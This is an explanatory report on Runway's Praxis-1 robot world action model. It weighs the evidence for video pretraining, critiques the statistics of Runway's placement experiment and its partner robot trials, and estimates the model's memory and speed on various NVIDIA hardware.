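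DreamZero also improved after seeing 12 minutes of video of people doing the unfamiliar tasks, with no record of their movements. Average progress on nine of the tasks rose from 38% to 54%. The standard errors are eight and ten percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller. If the gain holds up, it would be important for a company like Runway, because it suggests that plain video can teach a robot something about a specific task.

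In the Cosmos 3 comparison, NVIDIA trained two versions of the same robot policy with the same recipe and robot data, but from different starting checkpoints. Both checkpoints had been through video pretraining, and one had also had a middle stage of training on recorded movements of robots, cars, cameras and people's hands. The policy trained from that checkpoint succeeded on 36.8% of attempts on RoboLab-120, compared with 28.1% for the other. *Cosmos 3* credits the gain to the middle stage. NVIDIA also calls the result clear evidence that the improvement comes from the architecture, although both checkpoints had the same architecture.

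Action data therefore added 8.7 points. The checkpoint without it did about as well as π0.5, which scored 28.0%. This is a respectable result for video pretraining, since π0.5 had learned from far more robot data, but the Cosmos model is also nearly five times as large. Much of the middle stage's benefit seems to be faster training. In a test on an unfamiliar simulated robot, the checkpoint trained with action data succeeded 24.6% of the time after 500 training steps, while the other never succeeded. After 2,000 steps, they succeeded 97.4% and 95.2% of the time.

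### More video, better robots?

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) tested whether more video pretraining gives better results, using between 100 and 50,000 hours of first-person video of people. In familiar scenes, the success rate stayed between 87% and 89% regardless of the amount of video. In unfamiliar scenes, it rose from 49.1% to 73.2% as the amount increased, compared with 29.2% for a model that had no such pretraining.

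The study describes its results with the formula SR = a + b·log₁₀(H), where SR is the success rate, H is the number of hours of video, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in video adds the same number of percentage points, about nine in unfamiliar scenes. Going from 100 to 1,000 hours is easy, but going from 50,000 to 500,000 for the same gain is realistic only because video is so much more plentiful than robot data, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far.

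Two other studies found similar improvements on real robots. In *EgoScale* (2026), performance rose steadily as human video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) increased human video from zero to 7,831 hours while holding the robot data and the amount of training constant. Success on four tasks rose with each increase, and the gains cannot be due to longer training.

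The three studies used first-person recordings, in which hands are usually in view and close to the camera. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* also added estimates of the hand movements to its videos. Runway doesn't have quite this kind of video in abundance. A robot presumably learns much less per hour from a drone shot of a coastline or a conversation in a film.

More video can fail to help. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) pretrained VLAs on human video with different kinds of labels and tested each in 60 attempts on a real robot. With labels for hand motion, success rose from 55% without any video to 75% at 3,000 hours, then fell back to 55% at 5,000. With latent actions, which are codes a model learns from the video itself to represent the change between frames, success reached 85%. Scores on single tasks varied a lot, so the fall may be partly chance. More importantly, these models were VLAs, so a developer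 doesn't have to build a WAM to benefit from human video.

### The case for vision-language-action models

VLAs remain smaller and easier to run. Ye and colleagues concede that current VLAs make more than 20 predictions a second on consumer GPUs, while DreamZero makes seven on two data-centre chips. For a company that wants to put a computer in every robot, this could matter more than better results on unfamiliar tasks.

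VLAs should also be better at interpreting the user's instructions. Ye and colleagues give the example of a VLA that can follow the instruction "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The robot demonstrations don't have to include the singer, because the underlying model has already learned from the web what she looks like. A video model may have learned this as well, but it has had less training in connecting words to facts.

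Some of this knowledge gets lost when developers train the model to produce movements, and NVIDIA describes several ways to protect it. The advantage is hard to see on RoboLab-120. When *Cosmos 3* replaced the normal instructions with vague ones, π0.5's success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.2% and the Cosmos policy's from 36.8% to 20.6%, so both lost a little under half of their successes. This is weak evidence against the VLAs, because the benchmark's tasks may not need much general knowledge.

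The two kinds of model are also becoming harder to tell apart. Cosmos 3 has one set of weights for reading text and images, as in a vision-language model, and another for generating video and movements, and the two exchange information in every layer. Fast-WAM learns from video but doesn't generate it when the robot runs. According to NVIDIA, it performs nearly as well as a similar model that does generate video and runs several times faster, though so far only in simulation. Together with the results of mimic-video, this suggests that much of the benefit comes from what the network learns in pretraining, and that it may not have to generate video of what happens next each time the robot moves.

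### FLUX 3 Action

Black Forest Labs, known for its FLUX image generators, released FLUX 3 Action with open weights on 22 September 2026, eight days before Runway announced Praxis-1. Like Runway, it started with tools for making pictures and film. It says it moved into robotics for much the same reason as Runway, because images, video and sound provide far broader data than robot demonstrations.

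Black Forest Labs started with FLUX 3, a model pretrained on images, sound and especially video. It then trained the model on video and movements together and fine-tuned it for a particular robot. The resulting model is a joint WAM like DreamZero, with half as many parameters. It ranked first among open models on RoboLab-120, ahead of Cosmos 3 Nano.

Black Forest Labs also paired FLUX 3 Action with large reasoning models, which plan well but are too slow to control an arm directly, so FLUX 3 Action handles the movements. The company reports that faster control in this arrangement yields up to 54% more successes per dollar. The pairing is another way to make up for a WAM's weaker language understanding, and customers can choose which reasoning model to use.

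## The announcement of 30 September 2026 and its video-pretraining experiment

Runway dates its announcement of Praxis-1 to 30 September 2026, and press coverage began on 2 October. The announcement is short and is mostly film clips. In it, Runway presented Praxis-1 as its first world action model with open weights and promised a public release "in the coming months". Until then, three robotics companies (Noble Machines, Standard Bots and Ultra) would test the model on their own machines, and others could apply for early access. Runway said the tests would cover safety as well as performance, but didn't say what result would count as safe enough.

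Nobody outside Runway could check the model yet. *Runway Praxis-1* (Park, 2026), a detailed post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, reports that a search on 29 October found no weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Runway had also not disclosed the licence, the model's size and design, the format of its movement commands, the amount of training data or the success rate on any task. Some developers publish weights but forbid commercial use, so without the licence a robot maker couldn't know whether it could build a product on Praxis-1. Runway disclosed the licence and the size with the November release, six weeks after the announcement.

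### The argument from video

Runway starts from the shortage of robot data. It sees "no practical path" to collecting enough for household robots and self-driving cars, which often meet unusual situations. Driving is an odd example, because a car with a human driver can record steering and braking along with video at little extra cost. Household robots are a better example, since people rarely do chores by operating a robot remotely.

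Runway turns to video because people film and upload more of everyday life each day than any laboratory could record by teleoperation. To generate realistic video, a model has to learn how objects behave, how hands move and what a half-finished task looks like. Runway concludes that a policy built on such a model has "an enormous head start" over one built from action data alone. If so, a policy is limited by the amount of general video a model can train on, rather than by the number of demonstrations.

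Runway compares its video pretraining to the training of language models, which learned from whatever text was available and now handle situations unlike their training data. A language model's training data and output are both text, but web video contains no motor commands. The comparison therefore fits only the part of a world action model that predicts the coming scene, and the part that produces movements still has to learn from recordings of robots.

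Runway also describes video as "becoming infinite", because generated video is catching up with real video in quality and speed. This seems the weakest step in its argument, since generated video can add variety, such as new lighting or a different kitchen, but can't correct the generator's mistakes about physics. A policy trained on videos like Veo's toaster clip, in which the gripper changes, might learn those mistakes too.

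Kamil Sindi, Runway's chief technology officer, made the same case to the press. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Robot Report, paraphrases him as saying that performance rises with the volume of video, so the model's ceiling depends on the amount of video rather than the number of demonstrations. The summary cautions that Runway had published no success rates, working speeds or comparison with existing policies, and that Runway itself relayed the partners' feedback. It also notes that the 0.95 correlation from the simulator study, which Runway cites to support its bet on video, does not measure how well a robot performs.

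### The placement experiment

The announcement contains one experiment. Runway pretrained policies on 10, 100 or 1,000 hours of either web video or video of teleoperated robots. It then fine-tuned them and measured the "final placement error", presumably the distance between where an object ended up and where it should have been. After 1,000 hours of pretraining, the average error was 16.1 cm with web video and 16.0 cm with robot video. The averages cover 93 "evaluation pairs", a term Runway does not explain.

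Runway printed figures only for 1,000 hours, but Park estimated the errors at 10 hours from the graph.

| Pretraining video | Error after 10 hours (estimated) | Error after 1,000 hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web video | 18.2 cm | 16.1 cm | 2.1 cm |
| Teleoperated robot video | 18.6 cm | 16.0 cm | 2.6 cm |

As Park notes, Runway doesn't identify the robot or the task, or say how much robot data it used for fine-tuning. Runway also labels both lines on the graph "from scratch" without explaining the term. It most likely means that training started from random weights rather than from one of Runway's existing video models. If so, the experiment tested smaller-scale stand-ins for Praxis-1 rather than Praxis-1 itself, which builds on Runway's large-scale video pretraining.

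An error of 16 cm would leave a tennis ball, which is less than 7 cm wide, more than two ball-widths from its target. A gripper that missed the ball by that much would fail to grasp it.

The average may hide a mixture of good and bad attempts, though. If a robot leaves half the objects 5 cm from the target and the other half 27 cm away, the average is also 16 cm. The error bars are consistent with a spread of that size. Each bar shows one standard error, which is the standard deviation of the measurements divided by the square root of their number. Park reads the bars for web video as about ±1.1 cm. If each pair gives one measurement, the standard deviation is

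s ≈ 1.1 × √93 ≈ 10.6 cm

In the made-up example, the average is 11 cm. The robot may have placed some objects quite well and failed badly with others, so we can't tell from the average how often it succeeded. The average is still a reasonable way to compare pretraining data, because it can change with small improvements that wouldn't affect a count of successes.

### How sure is the match?

Web video and robot video gave almost the same error at 1,000 hours, but the measurement is too rough to show that they are equally good. If both averages have a standard error of 1.1 cm and are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

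√(1.1² + 1.1²) ≈ 1.6 cm

A 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about 3 cm in favour of web video to 3 cm in favour of robot video, so either kind could really be better by more than the policies gained from a hundred times more video. The interval would be narrower if Runway tested both policies on the same 93 arrangements of objects, as the word "pairs" might suggest.

The improvement from more video is uncertain for the same reason. Runway warns in its caption that differences smaller than an error bar are not significant. Park compares the 2.1 cm reduction for web video with the full length of the bar, 2.2 to 2.3 cm, and calls it borderline. The usual statistical test is stricter, requiring a difference of about 3 cm, which neither kind of video reached. More video probably did help a little, though, because both errors fell by similar amounts, and the average reduction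 of about 2.4 cm, with a standard error of 1.1 cm, just passes the usual test.

### What the experiment says about robot data

If the match is real, it would support using web video in place of robot video for pretraining, at least up to 1,000 hours. That would be useful because Runway's claim concerns third-person video, which is much easier to find than the first-person recordings used in the studies of human video in the previous section. The match is also a little surprising, since the robot videos presumably show grippers and tables much more like those in the final test.

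Runway fine-tuned every policy in the experiment, so the result would not show that developers can do without robot demonstrations. Spider's Web's *Roboty uczą się życia, oglądając filmy w internecie. Tak trzeba żyć* (2026) makes this point for Polish readers, explaining that watching a film doesn't immediately give a robot a new skill.

The experiment also doesn't support Sindi's claim that the ceiling depends on video and not on demonstrations. To test that, Runway would have had to vary both the number of demonstrations and the hours of video, and report which made more difference. mimic-video did vary the demonstrations, and found that a video-pretrained policy needed only a tenth as many as one built on a vision-language model. That is better evidence for Runway's position than its own graph, but it doesn't show whether more demonstrations would still help.

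The comparison may also leave out the most valuable part of the robot data, the commands that moved the robot. Teleoperation recordings contain these commands, but Runway's label, "teleop robot video", suggests that the policies saw only the video during pretraining. Training on recorded movements helped in NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 test.

The graph doesn't measure the separate claim of an "enormous head start", because it includes no policy without video pretraining. Two kinds of video can give the same error because both teach the policy a lot, or because the policy learns nearly everything from fine-tuning and the choice of video hardly matters. The fall from about 18 cm to 16 cm is some evidence against the second explanation, but including a policy with no video pretraining would have been a much better check.

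### A thousand hours and beyond

Web video becomes hard to replace only at hundreds of thousands of hours, well beyond all the public robot data, and the September graph stops far short of that. Even robot recordings are not scarce at the scale of Runway's experiment, since the AgiBot World collection alone has nearly 3,000 hours. *DreamDojo*, a world model for robots, learned from 44,000 hours of first-person human video, and YouTube receives 1,000 hours of new video every two minutes.

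The slope of the graph also sits awkwardly with Runway's claim about the bottleneck. With web video, the error fell by about 1 cm for each tenfold increase in hours. A full year of uploads to YouTube is about 263 million hours, or 5.4 tenfold increases above 1,000. If the trend continued in a straight line, training on all of it would give an error of

16.1 − 5.4 × 1.05 ≈ 10.4 cm

That is still wider than a tennis ball. Three data points can't support a forecast that far out, and a larger model might well learn more from each hour of video. But if the slope is roughly right, more video alone won't make a robot precise. Something else, such as the size of the model or the data used for fine-tuning, must account for much of a good policy's performance.

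Runway stated the result more firmly when it released the weights on 11 November, writing that its research "has shown" that web video matches teleoperated robot video for pretraining, and that the bottleneck therefore shifts to general video. The release announcement gives no new figures for this and refers readers to *Praxis-1*, Runway's technical post on the model's design, training and scaling.

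### The hard cases and the kitchen

The rest of the September evidence consists of video clips. Park noticed that the opening clip shows a baseball on the same table as the tennis ball, so the robot could have confused the two. In another clip, a robot on a moving base drives up to a shelf, takes a book and puts it away.

Four more clips show situations that, according to Runway, "defeat policies trained on demonstrations alone":

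- Many near-identical rigid objects, only one of which is the target. The policy has to keep track of the right one while the arm moves and blocks part of the view.
- Overlapping tableware. The robot can see only part of each piece, and lifting one may shift another.
- Ice and clear plastic. The camera sees the background through the object, which leaves few clues to its distance.
- Cloth. It has no fixed place to grip and changes shape as soon as the gripper touches it.

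Video pretraining could plausibly help with all of these tasks, because ordinary films contain plenty of crockery, ice cubes and laundry. But Runway doesn't show a policy without such pretraining attempting them, so readers have only the company's word that other policies fail. The *SPACE* test showed that some other policies can handle cloth.

A film of a success shows that the robot, cameras and model can together complete the task at least once, and how the robot moves and how fast. Runway plays these clips at normal speed, which helps because speeding up a film makes a slow robot look much better. But a film can't show how often the robot succeeds. If a policy has a success rate p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A policy that works only 10% of the time therefore has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a company needs only one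 success to film. Runway doesn't say how many attempts it filmed.

The clips of one policy working in a studio and a kitchen also don't show how often it succeeds. The studio has controlled light and a fixed rig, while the kitchen has a domestic counter and mixed light. Runway says it moved the policy between them "without retraining". This is a relevant test, but a policy that succeeded 90% of the time in the studio and 30% of the time in the kitchen could produce the same two clips. Runway doesn't say whether the fine-tuning data included kitchens. Two rooms are weak evidence for its statement that Praxis-1 works in any environment, "no matter how complex".

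Contact is another weak point to look for in Runway's clips, whose captions don't mention any slips or collisions. In *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, O'Shei (2026) asks whether models of this kind still work when unexpected contact makes the predicted video wrong. A plastic cup looks much the same under a gentle grip and a hard one until it buckles, and Runway doesn't list a touch sensor among the inputs. A policy that frequently takes new pictures may detect the problem in time to recover, although most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong prediction. O'Shei thinks only real work on the partners' robots can answer the question.

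## Tests on three partners' robots (September to November 2026)

Runway's announcement of Praxis-1 includes a clip from each of the three partner companies, so the model had already been put on their robots by then. Runway said the tests were meant to ensure "both efficacy and safety". It planned to try the model on different robots in different places, and to find and fix any shortcomings before general release.

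The general release came six weeks later. Runway named the same three launch partners in November as in September, though the word "including" means there may be others. Runway's two announcements and the press accounts give much more detail about some partners than others.

| Partner | Robot | Task | Fine-tuning data | Result | Speed of September clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noble Machines | Moby, a legged humanoid | Putting wooden planks in a container | About half an hour of examples | 15 of 15 attempts one by one, 6 of 10 with a disordered pile | Double |
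| Standard Bots | RO1, a six-axis arm | Probably pouring from a can | Not given | Not given | Double |
| Ultra | Two-armed warehouse packing robot | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

### Noble Machines and its humanoid

Noble Machines, which says it was founded in 2024, builds robots for heavy and dangerous industrial work. Oitzman (2026), in *Noble Machines exits stealth with Moby humanoid*, reports that former engineers from Apple, SpaceX, NASA and Caltech founded the company, which is based in Sunnyvale, California, and was formerly called Under Control Robotics. Its first robot, Moby, can lift 60 pounds (27 kg), compared with 35 pounds for Agility Robotics' Digit and 44 pounds for Figure 3. Noble says it had robots at a Fortune Global 500 company within 18 months of its launch.

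NVIDIA, which supplies Noble with chips and software, describes the work in a customer case study. Noble has taken two of its robots to a semiconductor facility to handle materials. In this kind of warehouse, Moby may have to carry cartons, trays and special containers between unpacking stations, conveyors and automated storage. NVIDIA says industrial customers need the robot adapted to their work in hours, without months of custom programming. A model that learns a task from very few examples would therefore be valuable to Noble.

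Noble's chief executive, Wei Ding, says in *automated ai2 and a pair of humanoid ceos*, an article from the automation trade association A3, that the company prefers proven technology and uses off-the-shelf actuators, the motors that move the joints. Its robot, Moby, wears Caterpillar work boots, after its first pair of discount shoes lasted about a month.

Noble's AI model also comes from outside the company. According to NVIDIA, Noble uses GR00T 1.7, NVIDIA's open vision-language-action model, and refines it with demonstrations that operators record by teleoperation in virtual reality. Praxis-1 was therefore a possible alternative to a policy Noble already had.

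Noble developed its own whole-body controller, which keeps Moby and its load stable on stairs, over debris and in tight spaces. Runway doesn't explain how Praxis-1 works with this controller. Presumably Praxis-1 decides what the arms should do, and Noble's software handles balance. Runway's caption for the Noble clip, "Bimanual manipulation", is consistent with this. If so, the test used a legged humanoid but mainly tested control of its two arms, and it provides little evidence about whether Praxis-1 can control legs.

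### The plank test

Praxis-1's task on Moby was to pick up wooden planks one by one and place them in a container. The figures below come from two summaries of an article in The Robot Report, a trade publication. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), which is AI-written, the model learned the task from half an hour of examples and succeeded in 15 of 15 attempts. It then cleared a disordered pile of unfamiliar planks in 6 of 10 attempts. O'Shei also reports the half hour of examples and the 6 of 10 result, and attributes both to Runway. Runway's release announcement did not include the figures.

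Half an hour is a small amount of data. It would hold about 106 demonstrations if each lasted 17 seconds, the average in the DROID dataset. Handling a plank may well take longer, so the number could be smaller. The session probably lasted more than half an hour, because someone had to put the planks back between recordings, but one operator could plausibly do it in a morning.

It is less clear how much Runway's video pretraining contributed. A photograph in Oitzman's March 2026 article, published almost seven months before Runway announced Praxis-1, shows Moby picking up a wooden board from a pile. The caption doesn't indicate whether a policy or a human operator was in control, but the robot was physically capable of the movement. Noble was also already claiming that its robots could learn new skills in hours. Fine-tuning GR00T 1.7 on the same half hour of examples and testing it on the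 same planks would be a useful comparison, but the published figures don't include one.

### How much 25 attempts can show

A perfect score in 15 attempts doesn't mean that the robot will always succeed. If a policy has a success rate p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 15 successes in a row is p¹⁵. The lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

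p¹⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/15) ≈ 0.78

The interval therefore runs from 78% to 100%. For the disordered pile, it runs from about 26% to about 88%. At the lower rate, the chance of six or more successes in ten is 2.5%, and at the upper rate, the chance of six or fewer is 2.5%.

Both ranges are too wide for planning. A robot handling 500 planks a day would fail 110 times at a 78% success rate and five times at 99%. Noble would need about 370 successes in a row to raise the lower end of the interval to 99%.

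The disordered pile seems to have been harder. If every attempt in both tests had the same chance of success, all four failures would fall among the ten pile attempts only about 1.7% of the time. But clearing a pile presumably means moving every plank in it, so each attempt includes several chances to fail. If the robot moves each plank successfully with probability q, it clears a pile of n planks with probability qⁿ.

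Suppose q is 0.95 and the pile has ten planks. The robot would then clear the pile about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), which matches the rate in the test. It would also have a 46% chance of 15 successes in a row with single planks. In that case, the longer task alone would explain the lower score, and disorder and unfamiliar planks might have made no difference.

With only three planks in the pile, q would have to be about 0.84 to give 60%, and the chance of 15 successes in a row would drop to 8%. That would suggest the new conditions made each plank harder. Neither summary specifies how many planks there were or whether the robot could try again after dropping one. The test changed the arrangement and the planks at once, so even a larger sample couldn't separate the two effects.

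Praxis-1 may have trouble with piles. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Runway publie Praxis-1, un modèle d'action du monde à poids ouverts* (2026), another AI-written summary, Runway acknowledges that the model is weaker with objects that look alike, ambiguous instructions and long sequences of actions. To clear a pile of planks, the robot has to see where one plank ends and the next begins, and keep going until the last one is gone. The admission also makes Runway's September clip of near-identical objects somewhat less impressive.

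A larger test used a Franka FR3, a laboratory arm that none of the three partners makes. Spider's Web reports that Praxis-1 completed 88 of 100 attempts at simple tasks such as moving objects, compared with 80 for FLUX 3 Action. The 95% interval for Praxis-1 is about 80% to 94%, much narrower than the intervals for the planks. With 100 attempts each, the eight-point lead over FLUX 3 Action could be due to chance. A laboratory table is also a much easier setting than a building site or a warehouse.

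### Standard Bots

Standard Bots makes industrial robot arms. Its RO1 has six joints, the minimum an arm needs to put its gripper at any position and angle within a region of space. The Franka arms in Runway's simulator study have seven, so a policy for a Franka arm would need changes to work on the RO1.

Runway's caption gives only the name of the arm and the speed of the clip. The preview image file is named "standard-bots-can-pour", which suggests that the arm pours something from a can.

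If so, the task is demanding. A robot that moves a plank mostly has to get the start and end of the movement right, but when it pours, the result depends on how far and how fast it tilts the can throughout, and it can't undo a spill. A proper test would report how much ended up in the target container over many attempts, with cans filled to different levels.

Runway shows the clip at double speed, which matters more here than it would for a plank. Pouring slowly gives a policy more time to see what is happening and correct the tilt, so the clean pour is less impressive than it looks in the clip.

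### Ultra

Ultra, also called Ultra Robotics, makes warehouse robots. In September, Runway captioned the clip of Ultra's robot "Mobile base", and Park's *Runway Praxis-1* uses the same description. Runway's November announcement calls it a dual-arm warehouse robot, while O'Shei calls it a dual-arm packing station. These descriptions can all be correct if the two arms are mounted on a wheeled base.

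It is unclear whether Praxis-1 also drives the base. Driving would add significantly to the task, because the cameras would move with the robot and an error in where it stops would shift everything the arms have to reach. If staff roll the robot into place and leave it there, the task is much closer to ordinary two-armed work at a table.

Packing may need both arms, with one holding a bag open while the other puts the product in. Le Fil Robotique wrote in October that Runway had trained Praxis-1 on tasks ranging from lifting cans to packing gift bags, but did not link either task to a partner. Runway gives no result for Ultra's robot and describes the amount of training it needed only as "light fine-tuning".

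### One checkpoint on three bodies

The partners all started from the "single Praxis-1 checkpoint" mentioned in Runway's release announcement, but after fine-tuning, the policy that puts planks in a container on Moby is different from the one that runs the RO1.

A single policy for all three robots would be a much stronger result. Runway would have to load the same weights onto each robot without further training, and the policy would have to produce the right commands for each one. Developers can train such a policy by combining recordings from several robots and specifying which robot the model is controlling. Running it on a robot that was not in the recordings would be harder still.

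Runway's wording has become more careful on this point. In September it described Praxis-1 as a model that "works across any embodiment or environment", which could suggest that it needed no adaptation. Runway now says on its robotics page that a checkpoint "adapts to new embodiments with fine-tuning".

Noble's half hour is the only published figure for a partner's data, so the others may have needed about as much or many times more. The three machines may also be less varied than they seem. If Noble's software controls Moby's legs and Ultra's base stands still while the arms work, Praxis-1 has controlled only two pairs of arms and a single arm.

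### What a factory would need to know

Success rates do not measure how fast the robots work. Runway labelled the clips of Moby and the RO1 as double speed, but neither of its announcements gives a cycle time, the average time from the start of one item to the start of the next over a long run. Le Fil Robotique criticises the Noble test for the same omission.

A factory would need to know both the cycle time and how often a person has to step in. A robot that handled a plank every 30 seconds would handle 120 an hour. If it failed on 5% of them and each failure needed a person, someone would have to help it every ten minutes. That might still be worthwhile if one worker could look after several robots and each problem took only a few seconds to fix. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the robot would need help about once per eight-hour shift.

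Short trials can miss problems that appear in continuous work. An engineer usually resets the scene after each attempt, but on a production line, a plank that lands badly in the container may get in the way of the next one. Lighting also changes during the day, grippers wear and motors heat up. NVIDIA's account of Moby lists overheating under load and changes in lighting and box placement among the problems Noble has to handle. A trial over several full shifts would show much more about these problems than another 15 separate attempts.

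The success rate also depends on what counts as a success. If an engineer straightened a plank and let Moby carry on, Noble could reasonably count the attempt either way. The summaries don't mention any interventions or describe the four failures with the pile. Each failure lowers the success rate by the same amount, whether Moby stopped with one plank left, which a worker could finish in a few seconds, or dropped a heavy plank, which could injure someone nearby.

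Runway reported no safety findings in its release announcement, although safety was half of the stated purpose of the tests. It also didn't list any gaps the partners found or say which ones it had closed. A factory operator would want to know how hard the robot pushes when it hits something unexpected, what it does when a person reaches into its workspace, and whether it stops when a camera fails. The answers will differ between the partners' machines. An industrial arm can usually brake and hold its position, but a humanoid that loses power while carrying 27 kg may fall over.

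Dexbotic, which also publishes a world action model, is more explicit about what users still have to do. It warns on its model page that use on a real robot requires independent safety validation, robustness tests and tests in the particular environment. The same advice makes sense for Praxis-1, because fine-tuning changes how the model behaves. Even a thorough safety report on Noble's version would cover only Moby, its planks and its surroundings, so a factory that fine-tuned the model for another robot would have to repeat the tests.

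## The release of 11 November 2026: the model and how it is adapted

Runway published Praxis-1's weights on Hugging Face and its inference and fine-tuning code on GitHub. Any company with a robot and a large enough GPU could then do what Runway's partners had been doing since September.

### The software around the model

Most developers will probably use Praxis-1 through tools they already have, such as LeRobot, Hugging Face's open library for robot learning. *FastWAM*, the library's page on another world action model, gives an idea of what LeRobot support involves. A developer selects the model by name in the settings, trains it with the library's standard command and loads the result like any other policy. A laboratory with recordings in LeRobot's format should therefore be able to try Praxis-1 with little new code.

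The laboratory can also compare it with similar models in the same library. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* describes two of them. LingBot-VA predicts video and movements together, chunk by chunk. VLA-JEPA learns to predict future frames during training but skips that prediction when the robot runs.

vLLM-Omni runs a model as a server that a robot contacts over a network. vLLM's *DreamZero* explains how to do this with NVIDIA's model. The server accepts requests in the format of OpenPI, Physical Intelligence's software for its π models, so a robot already set up for π0.5 should need few changes. If Praxis-1 uses the same format, developers could swap it in just as easily.

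Runway points developers to tutorials for NeMo Automodel, NVIDIA's library for training diffusion models. According to Hugging Face's *NeMo Automodel*, the same training script runs on anything from one GPU to hundreds of machines. The library can also compress the training videos in advance, which avoids repeating that work during training.

A developer without a suitable GPU can use Reactor, which runs Praxis-1 on its own computers. The robot then depends on a network connection, and its camera images leave the building. A hardware company can avoid both by running the model on a chip in the robot, which O'Shei considers a major advantage of open weights.

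### Inputs, outputs and experts

Runway describes Praxis-1 as a 27-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts diffusion transformer that predicts video and actions together. NVIDIA's leaderboard for RoboLab-120 lists it at 27.3 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as FLUX 3 Action and about eight times as many as π0.5.

The leaderboard also has a code for each model's inputs, and the one for Praxis-1 appears to stand for colour images and proprioception. That fits Runway's list of camera views, robot state and task. A few other entries also use depth, but Praxis-1 has to estimate distance from colour images. This makes the model easier to fit to a new robot, because any colour camera will do. It may also make grasping less precise, since 1X blamed poor depth for some of NEO's misses.

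Spider's Web reports that Praxis-1 plans the next 1.6 seconds of motion, the same length as DreamZero's chunks. A chunk of that length contains 24 movements if the robot accepts 15 commands per second, and 48 if it accepts 30. In the tennis ball task, one chunk might move the gripper to the ball and the next might close the gripper.

In an ordinary network, every parameter takes part in every calculation. A mixture of experts divides some or all of the network into parts, called experts, and uses only some of them at a time. The developer gets a larger model without a matching increase in computation. There are several ways to divide the work:

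- By noise level. Wan 2.2, an open video model, has one expert for the early steps, when the picture is mostly noise, and another for the later steps, which add detail.
- By type of data. The separate weights for reading and generating in Cosmos 3 are a similar arrangement.
- By learned routing. A small extra network chooses the experts for each piece of the input.

Runway's release announcement doesn't specify how Praxis-1 divides the work or how many parameters are active at each step, and refers readers to the company's technical post for the design. The number of active parameters affects the model's speed. If Praxis-1 had two equal experts and used one at a time, each step would use about 13.7 billion parameters, roughly as many as DreamZero has. The model would still need memory for all 27.3 billion, unless the computer loaded each expert only when needed.

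### Training stages

Praxis-1 must have gone through at least two stages of training before any partner fine-tuned it. The first was the video pretraining that Runway also uses for its general world models. This suggests that Runway developed Praxis-1 from its own video work, whereas NVIDIA built DreamZero on an open video model.

In a later stage, the model must have learned to produce motor commands from recordings of robots. Runway's remark that Google's RT-1 robot "never appeared in its training data" also implies that other robots did. Runway didn't say in its announcements how much robot data it used.

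NVIDIA reports training Cosmos 3, a comparable model, on 348 million videos and eight million action samples, or more than 40 videos for every action sample. Some of the action samples came from driving rather than from robots handling objects, so robot data made up an even smaller share of the total.

### How much memory it needs

A GPU works fastest when all of a model's weights fit in its own memory. Developers usually store each weight in two bytes, which for Praxis-1 comes to

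27.3 billion × 2 bytes = 54.6 GB

At one byte per weight, the weights total 27.3 GB. NVIDIA's leaderboard lists about 70 GB of memory for Praxis-1. If that run used two bytes per weight, about 15 GB went to other uses, such as intermediate results, earlier camera images and the software that processes the instruction and compresses the video.

The 70 GB of memory may not be a minimum. The leaderboard lists almost the same amount for FLUX 3 Action, whose seven billion parameters take up only 14 GB at two bytes each. It lists 40 GB for Cosmos 3 Nano, which has more than twice as many parameters. Software often reserves more memory than it needs when the GPU has plenty, so these figures are a poor guide to how little memory a developer would need.

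Runway names five NVIDIA products that can run the model. The table compares their standard memory with the size of the weights.

| Hardware | Typical use | Memory | Left over with 2-byte weights | Left over with 1-byte weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Data centre | about 180 GB | 125 GB | 153 GB |
| H100 | Data centre | 80 GB | 25 GB | 53 GB |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstation | 96 GB | 41 GB | 69 GB |
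| RTX 5090 | Desktop computer | 32 GB | Does not fit | 5 GB |
| Jetson Thor | On the robot | 128 GB, shared with the robot's other software | 73 GB | 101 GB |

All but the RTX 5090 have enough memory for the full 70 GB. Runway says the model runs on the RTX 5090 "out of the box", so its code presumably compresses the weights or keeps some of them outside the GPU's memory.

Quantisation compresses the weights by rounding each one so that it takes up less space. One byte per weight leaves only 5 GB for everything else, which is probably too little. Half a byte would reduce the weights to about 14 GB and leave 18 GB free. But coarser rounding changes the model's output slightly, and an error too small to notice in a video could matter when a gripper has to close on a thin handle. Developers should test the compressed version on the robot rather than rely on results from the full one.

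Offloading keeps part of the model in the computer's main memory and copies it to the GPU when needed. This preserves the original weights but takes time. The connection carries at most about 64 GB per second, so copying 30 GB takes

30 / 64 ≈ 0.47 seconds

If the computer had to do this for each of four noise-removal steps, copying alone would take 1.9 seconds, longer than the 1.6 seconds of motion the model plans. Dividing the experts by noise level would help a lot, because the computer could load one expert for the early steps and swap it for the other only once.

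### Speed on the robot

Jetson Thor has enough memory for Praxis-1 but is much slower than a B200. The best available comparison is Cosmos 3 Edge, NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA reports that a version trained for the DROID robot takes about 1.53 seconds to generate an action chunk on Jetson Thor, and describes this as real time.

Praxis-1 has nearly seven times as many parameters. If the time rose in proportion, each chunk would take

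1.53 × 27.3 / 4 ≈ 10.4 seconds

or about five seconds if only half the parameters were active at each step. A robot that paused to compute would then spend most of its time standing still. This is a rough estimate for a different model, and Runway may have made Praxis-1 much faster by using smaller images, lower precision or fewer noise-removal steps.

The number of steps greatly affects computing time. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* says that LingBot-VA takes about 20 steps to produce the video for each chunk and about 50 to produce the movements. DreamZero uses four for both. Black Forest Labs cut the computing time of FLUX 3 Action by about two-thirds by training a version that needs only one step. A similar reduction would cut the ten-second estimate for Praxis-1 to about three seconds, which is still too slow for continuous movement.

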